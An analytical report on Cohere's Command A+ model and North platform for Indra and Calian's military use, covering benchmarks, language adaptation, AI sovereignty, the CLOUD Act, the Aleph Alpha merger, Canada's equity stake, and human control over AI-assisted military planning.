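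Artificial Analysis has since made the index much harder. On the version in use in late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Command A+* shows a score of 6 for the model, against a median of 23 for large open-weight models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a leading closed model from September, scores 57 according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Command A+'s score fell from 37 to 6 because the tests got harder, but the model does perform well below the leaders.

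Size alone can't explain that gap. On 2 December, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 11 for MiniCPM5-15B, an open-weight model with about 15 billion parameters. Its weights would take less than 8 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. A customer that wants a capable model on modest hardware therefore has alternatives to Cohere, at least for the kinds of work the index covers.

How much the low score matters depends on the work. Artificial Analysis gives coding, science, knowledge work and general ability a quarter of the weight each, and tests mainly in English. An officer searching for old radio problems needs no physics and little code. But the index also tests reasoning about professional documents and completing tasks in business software, which are close to what Calian wants to try. Calian therefore has reason to test North carefully against a rival before recommending it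 to an army.

Command A+ did better at declining to answer instead of giving a wrong answer, which matters for military use. Artificial Analysis tests models on difficult factual questions and records whether they answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline to answer. When it didn't give a correct answer, the model declined 86% of the time, the best result of any model when Command A+ launched. But it answered only 9% of the questions correctly, got about 13% wrong and declined the other 78%.

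In Artificial Analysis's test, Kimi K3 answered 46 of every 100 questions correctly, got about 28 wrong and declined to answer about 26. Someone with no other source would learn far more from Kimi K3 than from Command A+. With RAG, the facts are supposed to come from the documents, so Command A+'s poor recall matters less and its caution is more useful. However, the test covers only what a model can recall unaided, so a model could do well on it and still misreport a log it was given.

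North 2 makes the customer less dependent on Command A+, because it also accepts models from other developers. But on an air-gapped network the customer would need a copy of the other model, and OpenAI, for example, doesn't publish the parameters of GPT-6 Astra. Some developers of closed models will install them on a government's own premises, as Google offers to do with Gemini, but the customer then depends on that company's terms. Otherwise the realistic substitutes are open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both Chinese, lead the open-weight models in Artificial Analysis's September rankings, according to a post archived by the newsletter The Code. The Canadian and Spanish militaries may not want to use either model for war planning.

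A customer that chooses Command A+ over GPT-6 Astra gets a much less capable model, especially on long tasks where an early mistake spoils the later work. In return, the model keeps working when the connection fails, and no supplier can switch it off or alter it. Command A+ was also faster on the index, taking 3.5 minutes per task compared with 19.2 for GPT-6 Astra, though it was running on Cohere's own service and might be slower on two GPUs. GPT-6 Astra cost US$6.24 per task, while a customer with its own servers pays for hardware, electricity and staff however many questions it asks.

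The smaller model may well be good enough for finding and summarising reports, because an officer can check the results against the sources in a few minutes. It is riskier for drafting a mission plan, where errors are harder to spot. An army could also use a stronger cloud model for unclassified work and Command A+ for the rest, but its staff would have to keep track of which one they were using.

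### What Indra and Cohere would each supply

The memorandum's division of work means that Indra would own or run the servers, store the documents and manage access to them. Cohere would deliver the model as a set of files to load onto those servers.

The announcements don't specify who would supply the search. Cohere's Compass could do it if Indra bought all of North, but if Indra took only the model, it would have to build the search itself or buy it elsewhere. That choice would affect who has to fix errors. If a summary for a Spanish staff officer omitted a damaged bridge, the search might have missed the report on the bridge, or the model might have received the report and left it out. The summary would look the same either way, so the companies would need a record of every step to tell whose engineers should fix it.

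Indra doesn't need an agreement with Cohere to use Command A+. Cohere released the model on 20 May, the day Indra announced the memorandum, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it without paying. The memorandum could add access to Cohere's engineers, North, later models and help with adapting them. If the partnership fails, Indra can still use the released version because Cohere can't take it back.

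### Adapting a model to Spain's languages

Cohere's documentation lists 48 languages for Command A+, including Spanish and Catalan but not Basque or Galician. It doesn't list Valencian separately. Linguists generally treat Valencian as a variety of Catalan, with some differences in vocabulary and grammar. For example, "I sing" is usually *canto* in Barcelona and *cante* in Valencia. A model trained mostly on texts from Catalonia will tend to write *canto*, and a Valencian public office might reject the text.

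Galician should be the easier of the two missing languages. It is closely related to Portuguese, which Command A+ supports, and also resembles Spanish. The model can probably already understand much Galician text, but getting it to write Galician consistently, without mixing in Portuguese or Spanish, is harder.

Basque builds long words by adding endings to a stem. For example, *etxeetatik* means "from the houses". A model trained on little Basque will split such words into many tokens, which slows it down and leaves less room for documents. Cohere says that redesigning how Command A+ divides text cut the tokens needed for Arabic by 20%, Japanese by 18% and Korean by 16%, but it gives no figure for Basque.

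To add a language, engineers usually continue the model's training on a large amount of text in that language. They mix in text in the languages the model already handles, because it can otherwise get worse at them. Then they train it on examples of questions and good answers, preferably written by native speakers, since translated examples tend to sound like translations. In 2024, researchers at the University of the Basque Country did the main step, continued training, to make Latxa from Meta's Llama 2. They used about 4.2 billion tokens of Basque, and Latxa became far better at Basque than the original model. An LLM's first training uses trillions of tokens, so a company like Cohere could manage this much additional training.

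Indra and Cohere would have to adapt the search as well. If Embed handles Basque badly, a Spanish query won't retrieve a Basque report, so the language model can't use it. Translating everything into Spanish first would be cheaper, but a mistranslated place name could hide a document from the search or send someone to the wrong village.

Cohere's published results don't establish how well Command A+ handles these languages. Its main translation score is an average over 50 language varieties, so strong results in French and German could offset a weak one in Catalan. The average covers only supported languages, which excludes Basque and Galician. The company's multilingual mathematics test covers Arabic, Japanese and Korean. A useful test for Indra would have native speakers of each language mark answers to the same questions, and would report results for the five languages separately.

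The language work probably matters more for Indra's civil plans than for defence. Spain's armed forces work in Castilian Spanish and multinational exercises run mostly in English, and Command A+ supports both. A small company in Galicia or an emergency control room in Bilbao has more use for the other languages. The armed forces might still need them during a flood or forest fire, when staff have to read messages from local councils and residents.

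## What makes an AI system sovereign

Indra in Madrid and Calian in Ottawa both call Cohere's technology sovereign. Cohere develops its models in Toronto, so at least Indra must mean something other than national origin.

### Narrow and broad definitions

Cohere's clearest definition comes from Ferris's testimony to the US Senate in March 2025. He described AI sovereignty as keeping both the data and the models in a particular country, on infrastructure owned by that country or the customer. He said developers "should have no access to the customer's data". Ferris thought this necessary only in certain cases and allowed that the term could cover other aspects too.

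This definition doesn't depend on who made the model. An Ontario army base that ran Kimi K3, a Chinese company's model, on its own closed servers would have sovereign AI. Ferris had good reason to define the term this way. He was speaking to American senators about what the Pentagon should buy, and a definition that required a domestic supplier would have ruled out Cohere, the Canadian company he represented.

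Cohere benefits from a broader definition of sovereignty in Canada. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Mark Carney tied "true sovereignty" to the ability to "build, adopt, and govern AI on our own terms", whereas Ferris's definition does not include building. Fortune (2026) similarly described sovereign AI efforts around the world as emphasizing local infrastructure, control of data, national priorities and local companies that develop their own powerful models. The base with the Chinese model would not meet either of these broader definitions.

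The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025, written for buying cloud services, is more detailed. It scores a supplier on eight objectives, including ownership, exposure to foreign law, control of data and AI, and the origin of parts and software. The supply chain counts for 20 per cent of the score, and data and AI for 10. A supplier could therefore keep all data in Europe and still get a mediocre score.

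*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three questions about the computers that run AI: which country they are in, which country's company operates them, and which country's company designed the chips. The answers often differ. A data centre near Toronto may belong to an American cloud company and contain American chips, but a politician could truthfully call it Canadian infrastructure.

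The table combines these approaches into six layers and compares them with Ferris's definition.

| Layer | What full control would require | Does Ferris's definition require it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | The files stay in the country, and the customer decides who can read them | Yes |
| **Operation** | The customer's own staff can run, update and repair the system | Partly: it covers who has the infrastructure, but not who has the skills |
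| **Model** | The customer has a copy and a lasting right to use and change it | Partly: the copy must be in the country, but he doesn't mention rights |
| **Chips** | The customer can replace them without a foreign government's permission | No |
| **Law** | No foreign court or government can order disclosure or stop the service | No |
| **Ownership** | Nobody can sell or redirect the supplier against the customer's interests | No |

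Hardly any country could pass all six. Even American AI companies depend on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. A military customer would do better to ask which of these dependencies could hurt it, how quickly that could happen, and what it could do in the meantime.

### The argument for Cohere

Cohere has never published its case as a formal argument, but its sales pitch to governments comes to roughly this:

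1. The customer's data stay on computers that the customer controls.
2. Cohere has no access to the data.
3. No foreign state can compel disclosure or cut off the supply.
4. The customer can carry on if Cohere fails or is sold.
5. Therefore the customer, and nobody else, controls its AI.

Ferris stated the claims about data and access more or less explicitly. He supported the other claims indirectly, by stressing that Cohere is independent of the big cloud companies and that its models run on chips from different manufacturers and in air-gapped environments.

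The claim that the data stay put is strong if the customer uses its own servers, especially on an air-gapped network. It is weaker if the customer wants a model trained on its own material. Ferris told the senators that Cohere's team could do this too, training specialised models on technical documents or intelligence reports. An LLM can memorise passages from its training text and repeat them later, so a model trained on secret reports would itself have to be treated as secret. If Cohere took a copy of the model back to Toronto to improve it, passages from the reports might leave with it.

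Custom training also conflicts with the promise that Cohere can't see the data. Somebody has to select the reports, check the results and find out why the model gets certain things wrong, which is difficult without reading any of the reports. Usually, engineers with security clearances solve this by working on the customer's premises and taking nothing away. Cohere would then hold no data, but a few of its employees would have read some. Repairs raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If North crashes on a closed network, the most useful evidence is often a log of what users asked, and an officer's questions can reveal a plan.

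Ferris's definition also covers only the developer. In Calian's trial, Calian would probably connect North to the training records and run it day to day, so its staff might see far more of the data than Cohere's. Armies are used to giving contractors security clearance for such work. But a customer that wants to know who can read its files should ask about the integrator and the data centre's owner as well as the developer.

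The claims about foreign states and continuity are harder to judge in general, because they depend on where the system runs and who might want to interfere with it.

### An air-gapped Canadian server with American chips

Suppose the Canadian army buys a server with two Nvidia chips, loads Command A+ and never connects it to an outside network. The army holds the data and the model, and its own staff run the system, so the chips are the only foreign part.

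The United States could not easily use Nvidia's chips to read the data, because the server is air-gapped and cannot send anything out. It would also struggle to switch the chips off, since even a chip with a kill switch would need a remote command to cross the air gap. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches or back doors, but an army can't fully verify this because a modern chip has tens of billions of transistors.

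The US government has more influence over the next purchase because it controls exports of advanced AI chips and can change the rules quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited how many of these chips most countries could buy. It exempted 18 close partners that Washington had selected, including Canada and Spain. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before its main provisions took effect.

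For a small system, this risk is manageable. The army could store a few spare chips, bought for tens of thousands of dollars each, which might keep the system running through several years of an embargo. It couldn't do the same for developing new models, because that takes thousands of chips and Cohere has to keep buying newer ones to avoid falling further behind. A Canadian base could therefore go on using Command A+ long after Cohere had lost the means to produce a good successor.

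Cohere's reply is that its models are "hardware agnostic". According to Ferris, they can run on different chip technologies, which helps a customer avoid dependence on one vendor. This is useful if Nvidia raises its prices or runs out of stock, but it is little help against an American export ban, because Nvidia's main rival, AMD, is also American and would be subject to the same rules.

Canada has few alternatives of its own. *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) mentions Taalas and Tenstorrent, which both design AI chips, as examples of the AI companies that Ottawa doesn't want to see bought up or drawn to the United States. Even if the two had stayed in Canada, they would probably have relied on factories in Asia to make their chips.

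### A foreign-owned cloud on Canadian soil

Suppose that Calian starts with unclassified training records in a Quebec data centre that belongs to an American cloud company. The records never leave Canada. People who object to this arrangement usually cite the US CLOUD Act (the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act). The Act's effect is important but narrower than they often suggest, since it does not let American officials browse through any American company's servers at will.

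The CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American investigators obtained a warrant for them in 2013, and Microsoft argued that a US warrant did not apply to data in Ireland. An appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress passed the act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court had decided the case, and settled the question in the investigators' favour. The act requires providers of communications or remote computing services to preserve or hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States.

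The Act did not create a new kind of search, so investigators still need a warrant, court order or subpoena under existing US law. For the contents of files or messages they normally need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to believe the search will find evidence of a crime. The Act also doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt what they store. American intelligence agencies have separate powers under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and an army would probably worry more about those than about a fraud investigation.

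A provider can ask the court to cancel or limit an order. The CLOUD Act sets out a procedure for this, but only if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and disclosure might break the law of a country that has a special agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements, and Canada opened negotiations for one in 2022. Without an agreement, the provider can still ask the judge to consider Canadian law under older principles of respect between legal systems, but the outcome is less certain.

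In the Quebec example, an American prosecutor investigating a contractor's bills for a joint exercise could get a warrant for some of the training records. If the cloud company could retrieve them, it would have to comply or fight the warrant in court. The Canadian army might never find out, since a court can order the company to keep the warrant secret. This may be rare. Anton Carniaux of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that it had not happened to the French public data in question, but that he couldn't guarantee it never would.

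Encryption protects data less in AI systems than in plain storage. If the army encrypts its archive and keeps the keys, the cloud company can hand over only scrambled files. But North has to search and read the documents, so at some point they must be readable in the computer's memory. Some newer chips can shield this memory even from the data centre's operator, a technique called confidential computing. The customer then has to trust the chip's designer, which is also likely to be American.

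The CLOUD Act applies to companies under US jurisdiction, whoever owns them, so Canadian ownership would not automatically solve the problem. Cohere has a headquarters in San Francisco and an office in New York, so an American court could probably order it to produce customer data that it held in Canada. Cohere's Canadian nationality may therefore give little protection to customers who use its hosted service, but Cohere has no customer data to produce when a customer runs North on its own servers.

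This supports Ferris's practical point to the senators that high-security customers typically avoid the public cloud for sensitive data. It also weakens Cohere's claim to be special, because the private installation keeps the data out of reach, and an American company that offered the same kind of installation could protect them about as well.

Cohere has used a foreign-owned cloud. In December 2024 the Canadian government promised it up to C$240 million for computing power under a programme meant to strengthen Canada's own AI capacity. Cohere chose a new data centre in Ontario run by CoreWeave, an American company. The CLOUD Act matters less there because the computing was for developing models, not storing military files. But CoreWeave could still fall under American sanctions or export rules, and the chips would also be American.

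### A Spanish force that relies on a Canadian model

Cohere is a foreign supplier to Spain. If the Spanish army used Command A+ through IndraMind, the data could stay on Spanish servers under Spanish law, and Indra, which is partly state-owned, could run the system. That would satisfy Ferris's definition but not Carney's, if applied to Spain, because Spain would not have built the model.

The army would be well protected against a sudden loss of service. Command A+ is a file that the customer can keep under an open licence, so a dispute between Ottawa and Madrid would not stop a copy already in Spain. In March 2025, by contrast, the Trump administration suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through a US government programme. Ukraine regained access within days, but it could not keep the service running in the meantime because fresh images have to come from the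 supplier every day.

Spain would depend on Canada more for later versions. Canada requires permits for exports of software specially designed for military use, even to most allies. If Cohere adapted a model for Spanish mission planning, the Canadian government could delay or refuse the permit for an update. North is also proprietary, unlike Command A+, so Indra would need a contract that let it keep using the platform. The Spanish army could probably manage with an ageing system for a year or two while it found another supplier. A refusal would be more serious if the army had just discovered a major flaw during a crisis.

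Customers also depend, less obviously, on how the model was trained. Cohere's staff decide which texts a model learns from and which requests it should decline, and those choices affect what it writes. Suppose a Spanish staff officer asks for a background note on Ceuta and Melilla, the two Spanish cities on the African coast that Morocco claims. The model might call them "disputed", a word the Spanish government would reject. Indra could find and correct such tendencies in a model whose parameters it holds, but only if it knew what to look for. Cohere hasn't given customers the full training data, which they could search for the cause.

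Spain could reduce these risks by choosing a supplier from the European Union, such as France's Mistral AI. France and Germany have been moving toward EU suppliers. BMDS, the German ministry for digital affairs, describes a partnership of the two governments with Mistral and the German software company SAP that is open to other European providers. The partners planned to sign a binding framework agreement by mid-2026. A purely Canadian company would not qualify under the usual meaning of "European".

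Cohere has a commercial reason to become at least partly European. heise online's *AI Collaboration* reported in April 2026 that cloud and AI providers could in future have to meet certain criteria to serve European public authorities. It also reported that Aidan Gomez counted access to those authorities among the advantages of a merger with a German company.

### The merger with Aleph Alpha

That company is Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg. Germans once hoped it would become a German rival to OpenAI, but Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported that it had stopped developing large language models like OpenAI's and turned to specialised applications for businesses. Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced plans to combine on 24 April 2026. Cohere's shareholders were to receive about 90 per cent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 per cent, according to the German newspaper Handelsblatt,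 cited by Mukherjee and Ersen. Financially, this is much closer to a Canadian takeover of a German firm than to a merger of equals.

The two companies signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. Cohere said the deal was still subject to final regulatory approvals but did not name the regulators. The combined company will be called Cohere and have more than 1,000 employees, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg. Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, is to become chief operating officer when the deal closes.

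It is unclear whether Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha is complete. On 29 October, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (McLauchlan, 2026) described Cohere as "in the final steps" of the acquisition. Four days later, *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026) described Aleph Alpha as having "recently merged" with Cohere. That article was about the Canadian government's investment and mentioned the merger only in passing, so the phrase may have been shorthand for a deal that was nearly done. Without an announcement from the companies or a regulator, it is safer to treat the merger as agreed and possibly complete.

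A merger changes little at first for a customer that already has the software on its own servers, because the model keeps running and contracts normally continue with the new company. But the new owners may later drop a product, raise the price of support or move the specialists to other work. To protect itself, a customer can negotiate a contract that lets it withdraw if control of the supplier changes. The contract can also require the supplier to deposit North's source code with a third party, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. This arrangement, called escrow, is useful only if the customer has programmers who could work with the code. Neither Indra nor Calian has mentioned such terms.

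A merger abroad can also make a company subject to another country's law. If engineers in Heidelberg helped to write a military version of North, Germany might require its own export licence before Cohere could deliver the software to some customers. German governments have at times held up other countries' arms exports because the arms contained German parts. German controls would rarely matter for sales to Canada or Spain, but they could matter to Calian if it hoped to sell the same training system outside NATO.

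Cohere argues that having more than one home country makes it safer. In Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse*, Scheer presents the combined company as a choice for organisations that don't want to hand control of their AI "to a single provider or jurisdiction". The partners plan to offer the technology on STACKIT, the cloud service of Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl. A German authority could then use Cohere's models without an American cloud company, which would reduce its exposure to the CLOUD Act.

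Scheer's argument works for a customer that fears dependence on the United States, but a second jurisdiction complicates matters for one that wants a single government to be answerable for its supplier. When Cohere (2026) announced the September agreement, it promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". A right for Canada or Germany to veto a sale would be a meaningful safeguard, but an advisory board would do little for an army.

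### Who owns Cohere

American technology companies have owned parts of Cohere for years. In August 2025, Cohere raised US$500 million at a valuation of US$6.8 billion from investors including Nvidia, AMD Ventures and Salesforce Ventures. Two Canadian venture capital firms, Radical Ventures and Inovia Capital, led the round, and PSP Investments, which manages Canadian public-sector pensions, took part. The following month, the Business Development Bank of Canada, which the federal government owns, and Nexxus Capital Management added a combined US$100 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). Federal money was therefore in Cohere a year before Ottawa announced its own investment.

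*Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) cites a count by the data firm CB Insights of more than 60 investors in Cohere. The sizes of most of their stakes are not public. Nvidia's minority stake doesn't let the US government read Cohere's customers' data, and Cohere's San Francisco office probably exposes it more to American law than its American shareholders do. But Nvidia also makes the chips that Cohere needs, so it would have a reason to object if Cohere wanted to move its customers to a rival's chips.

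On 29 October 2026, Cohere (2026) announced the initial close of its Series E funding round, meaning that some investors have completed their part while the company continues to look for others. Cohere aims to raise up to C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*, reported that Cohere wouldn't disclose how much investors had committed so far, though its chief financial officer told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it".

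Schwarz Group leads the round. Bell Ventures, Bullhound Capital and the Canadian government are new investors. Nvidia, Inovia and Prosperity7 Ventures, a fund belonging to the Saudi oil company Aramco, had invested before. The investors include companies from Canada, the United States, Germany and Saudi Arabia.

Reports about Cohere mention two different sums of 1.6 billion. The company raised about US$1.6 billion between 2019 and April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startups Cohere, Aleph Alpha to merge with $600M in new funding* (2026). The Canadian government's new commitment is C$1.6 billion, which is worth about 30 per cent less. The table converts the main figures at about C$1.40 to the US dollar, the exchange rate implied by Dina's report.

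| | Canadian dollars | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| **Raised from 2019 to April 2026** | about 2.2 billion | about 1.6 billion |
| **Target of the October 2026 round** | up to 7 billion | up to 5 billion |
| **Ottawa's commitment within that round** | up to 1.6 billion | up to 1.14 billion |
| **Schwarz Group's commitment** | about 840 million | 600 million |
| **Valuation without the new money** | about 28.8 billion | 20.5 billion |
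| **Valuation in Cohere's announcement** | 35.7 billion | about 25.4 billion |

The difference between the two valuations is almost exactly the C$7 billion that Cohere wants to raise, so the higher one must include the new money. If Cohere raises the full amount and Ottawa pays its full C$1.6 billion for ordinary shares at the same price as everyone else, the government will own about 4.5 per cent of the company (1.6 ÷ 35.7).

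By the same calculation, Schwarz's US$600 million would buy about 2.4 per cent. Schwarz is also a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha and would receive part of the 10 per cent set aside for that company's owners, so it could end up with a larger stake in Cohere than the Canadian government. These estimates are rough because Schwarz's money, which SiliconANGLE describes as a "structured financing commitment", may not all go into shares, and because special shares can carry extra votes.

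### What Ottawa gets for its money

A 4.5 per cent stake would not normally let the government stop a sale or choose the chief executive, so the government's influence depends on the conditions attached to the investment. The Prime Minister of Canada listed five. By 2030, Cohere must create at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure there. It must also remain incorporated and headquartered in Canada, invest in Canadian research partnerships with openings for students and graduates, and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government will pay in stages, and there will be regular reports on Cohere's progress.

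The headquarters condition allows Cohere to have a headquarters in Berlin as well as one in Canada. Cohere could probably meet the published wording even if a foreign company bought all its shares, as long as the Canadian company still existed and kept its head office. The published conditions don't cover who may own Cohere, where it must keep its models, or whether it must continue supplying the Canadian forces in a crisis. The full agreement may cover these points.

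Paying in stages gives the government some power over Cohere, since it can withhold the next instalment if the company breaks a promise. That power ends with the last payment, so if Ottawa pays everything by 2028, it will have less power over the company two years before the jobs and the computers are due.

The computing condition will also increase Cohere's need for foreign chips. Processors make up a large part of the cost of an AI data centre, and most of them will presumably come from Nvidia. Canada would have more control over where Cohere develops its models, but little more control over the supply of equipment.

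### The dispute over the public stake

The opposition Conservatives want to see the terms of the deal. Adam Chambers, a Conservative MP, told McIntyre that he welcomed Cohere's growth but did not know why the government had to become a shareholder for the company to succeed. He argued that if the terms were good for investors, Canada's large pension funds and other private investors should have supplied the money. Leslyn Lewis, the party's AI critic, asked how much of Cohere Canadians would own, what say they would have, and what would happen if the company were sold or missed its targets. The Canada Development Investment Corporation, the state-owned company that negotiated the deal, declined to disclose the terms.

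Chambers has a strong point about the money. Nvidia, Schwarz and Bell were all willing to invest, and Ottawa accounts for less than a quarter of the target, so Cohere could probably have raised a large sum without the government's money. The better defence of the stake is that the government bought promises that private investors would have had no interest in demanding. A pension fund wants a good return and doesn't much mind whether Cohere's next data centre is in Alberta or Texas. But that defence depends on the promises being firm, and the government hasn't shown that they are.

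Existing law partly answers Lewis's question about a sale. Under the Investment Canada Act, the federal government can review foreign investments on national security grounds and block them, whether or not it owns shares. Ottawa therefore didn't need a stake in Cohere to prevent a hostile foreign takeover. But it may have needed one to keep the company's new jobs, research and computers from gradually going elsewhere while Cohere remained legally Canadian.

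Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, defends the investment in roughly those terms. In a November interview with Soltys about keeping AI companies in the country, he said it was his job to give them reasons not to leave. Nichols (2026) reports in *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* that François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, described the company that way and foresaw a larger role for the state in creating domestic champions.

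The size of the investment has also drawn criticism. Scott (2026), in *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, reported that it was probably the largest federal equity investment in a single private technology company, and three times the size of a fund Ottawa had set up for a similar purpose. Technology executives and nationalists celebrated, while policy specialists questioned whether the government should pick winners at all. Venture capitalists wanted to know which milestones Cohere had to reach and what control the government would get. Solomon has said more such investments will follow.

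Soltys quotes Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a group that campaigns on economic policy, warning that the federal government is turning into "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator" of the firms it backs. Her objection applies directly to defence. If the Canadian army tested North against a rival product and North did slightly worse, the officers running the test might feel pressure to find it good enough, even without an order. They have no personal stake in Cohere, but their government would lose money and face embarrassment if the company lost a prominent contract at home.

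The stake could also help the Canadian army if it relied on North. As a shareholder, the government may learn early that Cohere is short of money or considering a sale, and it has a reason to keep the company in business through a bad year. Spain would have no such protection. If Cohere had too few engineers to serve both countries, the Canadian government, as a part owner, would be well placed to ask Cohere to serve Canadian forces first.

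## Advice and decision in military planning and command

Neither announcement mentions weapons or targeting. Indra and Calian describe software that helps officers decide, but a headquarters could use it in ways that leave them little to decide. How much officers still decide depends on how much of the work the software does first and what they have time to check afterwards.

### Five roles for AI in a headquarters

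The table lists five roles AI could play in a military staff, from least to most independent, and shows where the announced uses fit.

| Role | What the software does | What people still do | Announced uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding and summarising** | Picks out information and condenses it | Judge what it means and make the plan | Indra: analysis, interoperability, combining information from many sources. Calian: insights for operations and training |
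| **Drafting** | Writes a plan, order or schedule | Correct and approve it | Both: mission planning. Calian: operational workflows |
| **Recommending** | Compares options and favours one | Choose | Indra: "recommendations and options for action". Calian: perhaps decision support |
| **Acting unless stopped** | Announces a step and takes it after a delay | Object in time | None |
| **Acting alone** | Takes steps without asking | Set limits beforehand and switch it off | None |

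Canada's defence department has already tried AI in the most modest role. Its AI strategy describes a prototype chatbot that answers questions about military dress rules and links to the relevant passage (Department of National Defence, 2024). Its developers put its accuracy at over 90 per cent. An error rate of nearly one in ten would be tolerable if the worst result is that someone wears the wrong item of uniform.

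Indra goes further than Calian because it refers to recommendations, and a recommendation gives a preferred answer. Calian's term, "decision support", is vaguer and could mean anything from a search tool to a ranked list.

None of the announced uses requires software that acts by itself, but "operational workflows" could gradually come to include it. A supply officer might at first approve every order for spare parts that a North agent prepares. Later the officer might let orders under C$500 go through after an hour unless someone objects, and eventually stop reviewing them. The software would be the same throughout, so an army can't tell from the product's name or brochure whether it will be used to advise or to decide.

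In its description of the trade platform for small companies, Indra Group says that people will make the final decision. It does not say this in its paragraphs on defence. Indra may have thought the point too obvious to mention for defence, since a recommendation needs someone to receive it, but it did mention it for export deals.

Military writers often describe these roles in terms of a loop of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person interrupts it, and with the human out of the loop, it acts alone. All the announced uses appear to keep a human in the loop, but this is a weak guarantee because an officer who approves 200 items an hour without reading them still meets that definition.

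Critics of autonomous weapons therefore ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that diplomats have discussed for over ten years without agreeing on a definition. In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro (2026) discuss it as a way to reduce the risks of military AI, along with oversight throughout a system's life and limits built into its design. In staff work, it would mean roughly that officers understand what they are approving, have the time and information to check whether it is wrong, and are free to choose a different option.

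### A maintenance schedule

In 2018 the Royal Canadian Navy asked defence researchers whether they could predict breakdowns using data from the sensors on its ships. According to the Canadian strategy, the researchers trained neural networks on three years of data from four systems, including the propulsion engine and the gearbox, to recognise the anomalies that came before a failure. In the first results, the networks predicted the need for repairs up to a week ahead 75 per cent of the time, with some false alarms.

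An LLM could turn predictions based on engine sensor data into a repair schedule and attach the right pages of the manual, but it is the wrong tool for reading the sensors. Thales and Cohere are working on AI for maintaining the navy's ships.

If the schedule lists a diesel generator first, the chief engineer has days to open it and look. A false alarm wastes a few hours' work. The engineer also knows things that the software's data may not include, such as that the ship sails on Thursday and the generator can wait. The schedule is real advice because the engineer can check it and ignore it if it is wrong.

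The failures that the software misses are more worrying. If a ship has twelve failures a year and the software predicts nine, three come without warning. Regular inspections might have caught some of them. If the navy saves money by inspecting only the machines that the software flags, the others go unchecked without any engineer deciding on a particular day to leave them alone.

The Spanish army already has a system of this type, Indra's SILPRE. Martínez Morán, Aznar and Díez Ruiz cite it in the Spanish defence ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa (2026), as an example of AI that leaves the commander in charge. The logistics officer weighs the failures it predicts against the operational situation and strategic priorities, which the system can't assess.

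### A summary of allied reports

Spanish troops serve in the NATO brigade that Canada leads in Latvia, so a multinational exercise there would suit both of Cohere's partners. In a hypothetical case, a Spanish officer in such an exercise asks an AI system whether tanks can cross a bridge. According to a Spanish report from yesterday, the bridge carries 60 tonnes. According to a Latvian report from this morning, the bridge is damaged, but that report is marked for Latvian and Canadian readers only.

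The system correctly follows its access rules by withholding the Latvian report, and answers that the bridge carries 60 tonnes, with a reference. The officer checks the reference, finds that it supports the answer, and sends the tanks. The officer has formally made the decision, but without knowing the crucial fact in the withheld report.

The system could display a notice that it has left out one report. The officer would then know to telephone the Latvians, which takes five minutes. But the officer would also learn from the notice that an ally is withholding information about the bridge, so the allies would have to agree beforehand on when the system may show such notices.

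Summaries can also make evidence look stronger than it is. If Canadian and Spanish reports both mention enemy vehicles in a wood, a summary may present the sighting as confirmed by two nations, even if both reports came from the same drone flight. Intelligence staff call this circular reporting, and an experienced sergeant might spot it from the matching times. Software can spot it only if the reports list their sources and the system compares them.

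With an hour to spare, the officer can put most of these problems right by reading the originals and calling the allied liaison officers.

### A ranked list and ten minutes to choose

Suppose an opposing force has crossed a river and the brigade commander has ten minutes to respond. The system offers three courses of action, each two pages long, with a counterattack listed first. At two minutes a page, reading all three takes twelve minutes, so the commander will probably read the first carefully and glance at the others.

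The order of the list therefore matters a great deal, and it can depend on how the criteria are weighted, which the commander never sees. Whoever sets those weights comes close to choosing the plan. Suppose the system gives the counterattack 9 out of 10 for speed and 5 for the safety of the brigade's own troops, while holding the present line gets 6 and 8. If speed counts for 60 per cent of the total, the counterattack ranks first by 7.4 to 6.8. If it counts for 40 per cent, holding the line ranks first by 7.2 to 6.6.

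An LLM may not use explicit weights. It can write a fluent explanation of why the counterattack is best, but that explanation may not describe how it produced the ranking. The commander could spend the ten minutes checking reasons that had little to do with the result.

The system may also omit the best option. For example, a neighbouring brigade might be able to shell the crossing, but its offer of help is in a folder the system didn't search. Three numbered options look like a complete set, and ten minutes is little time to think of a fourth.

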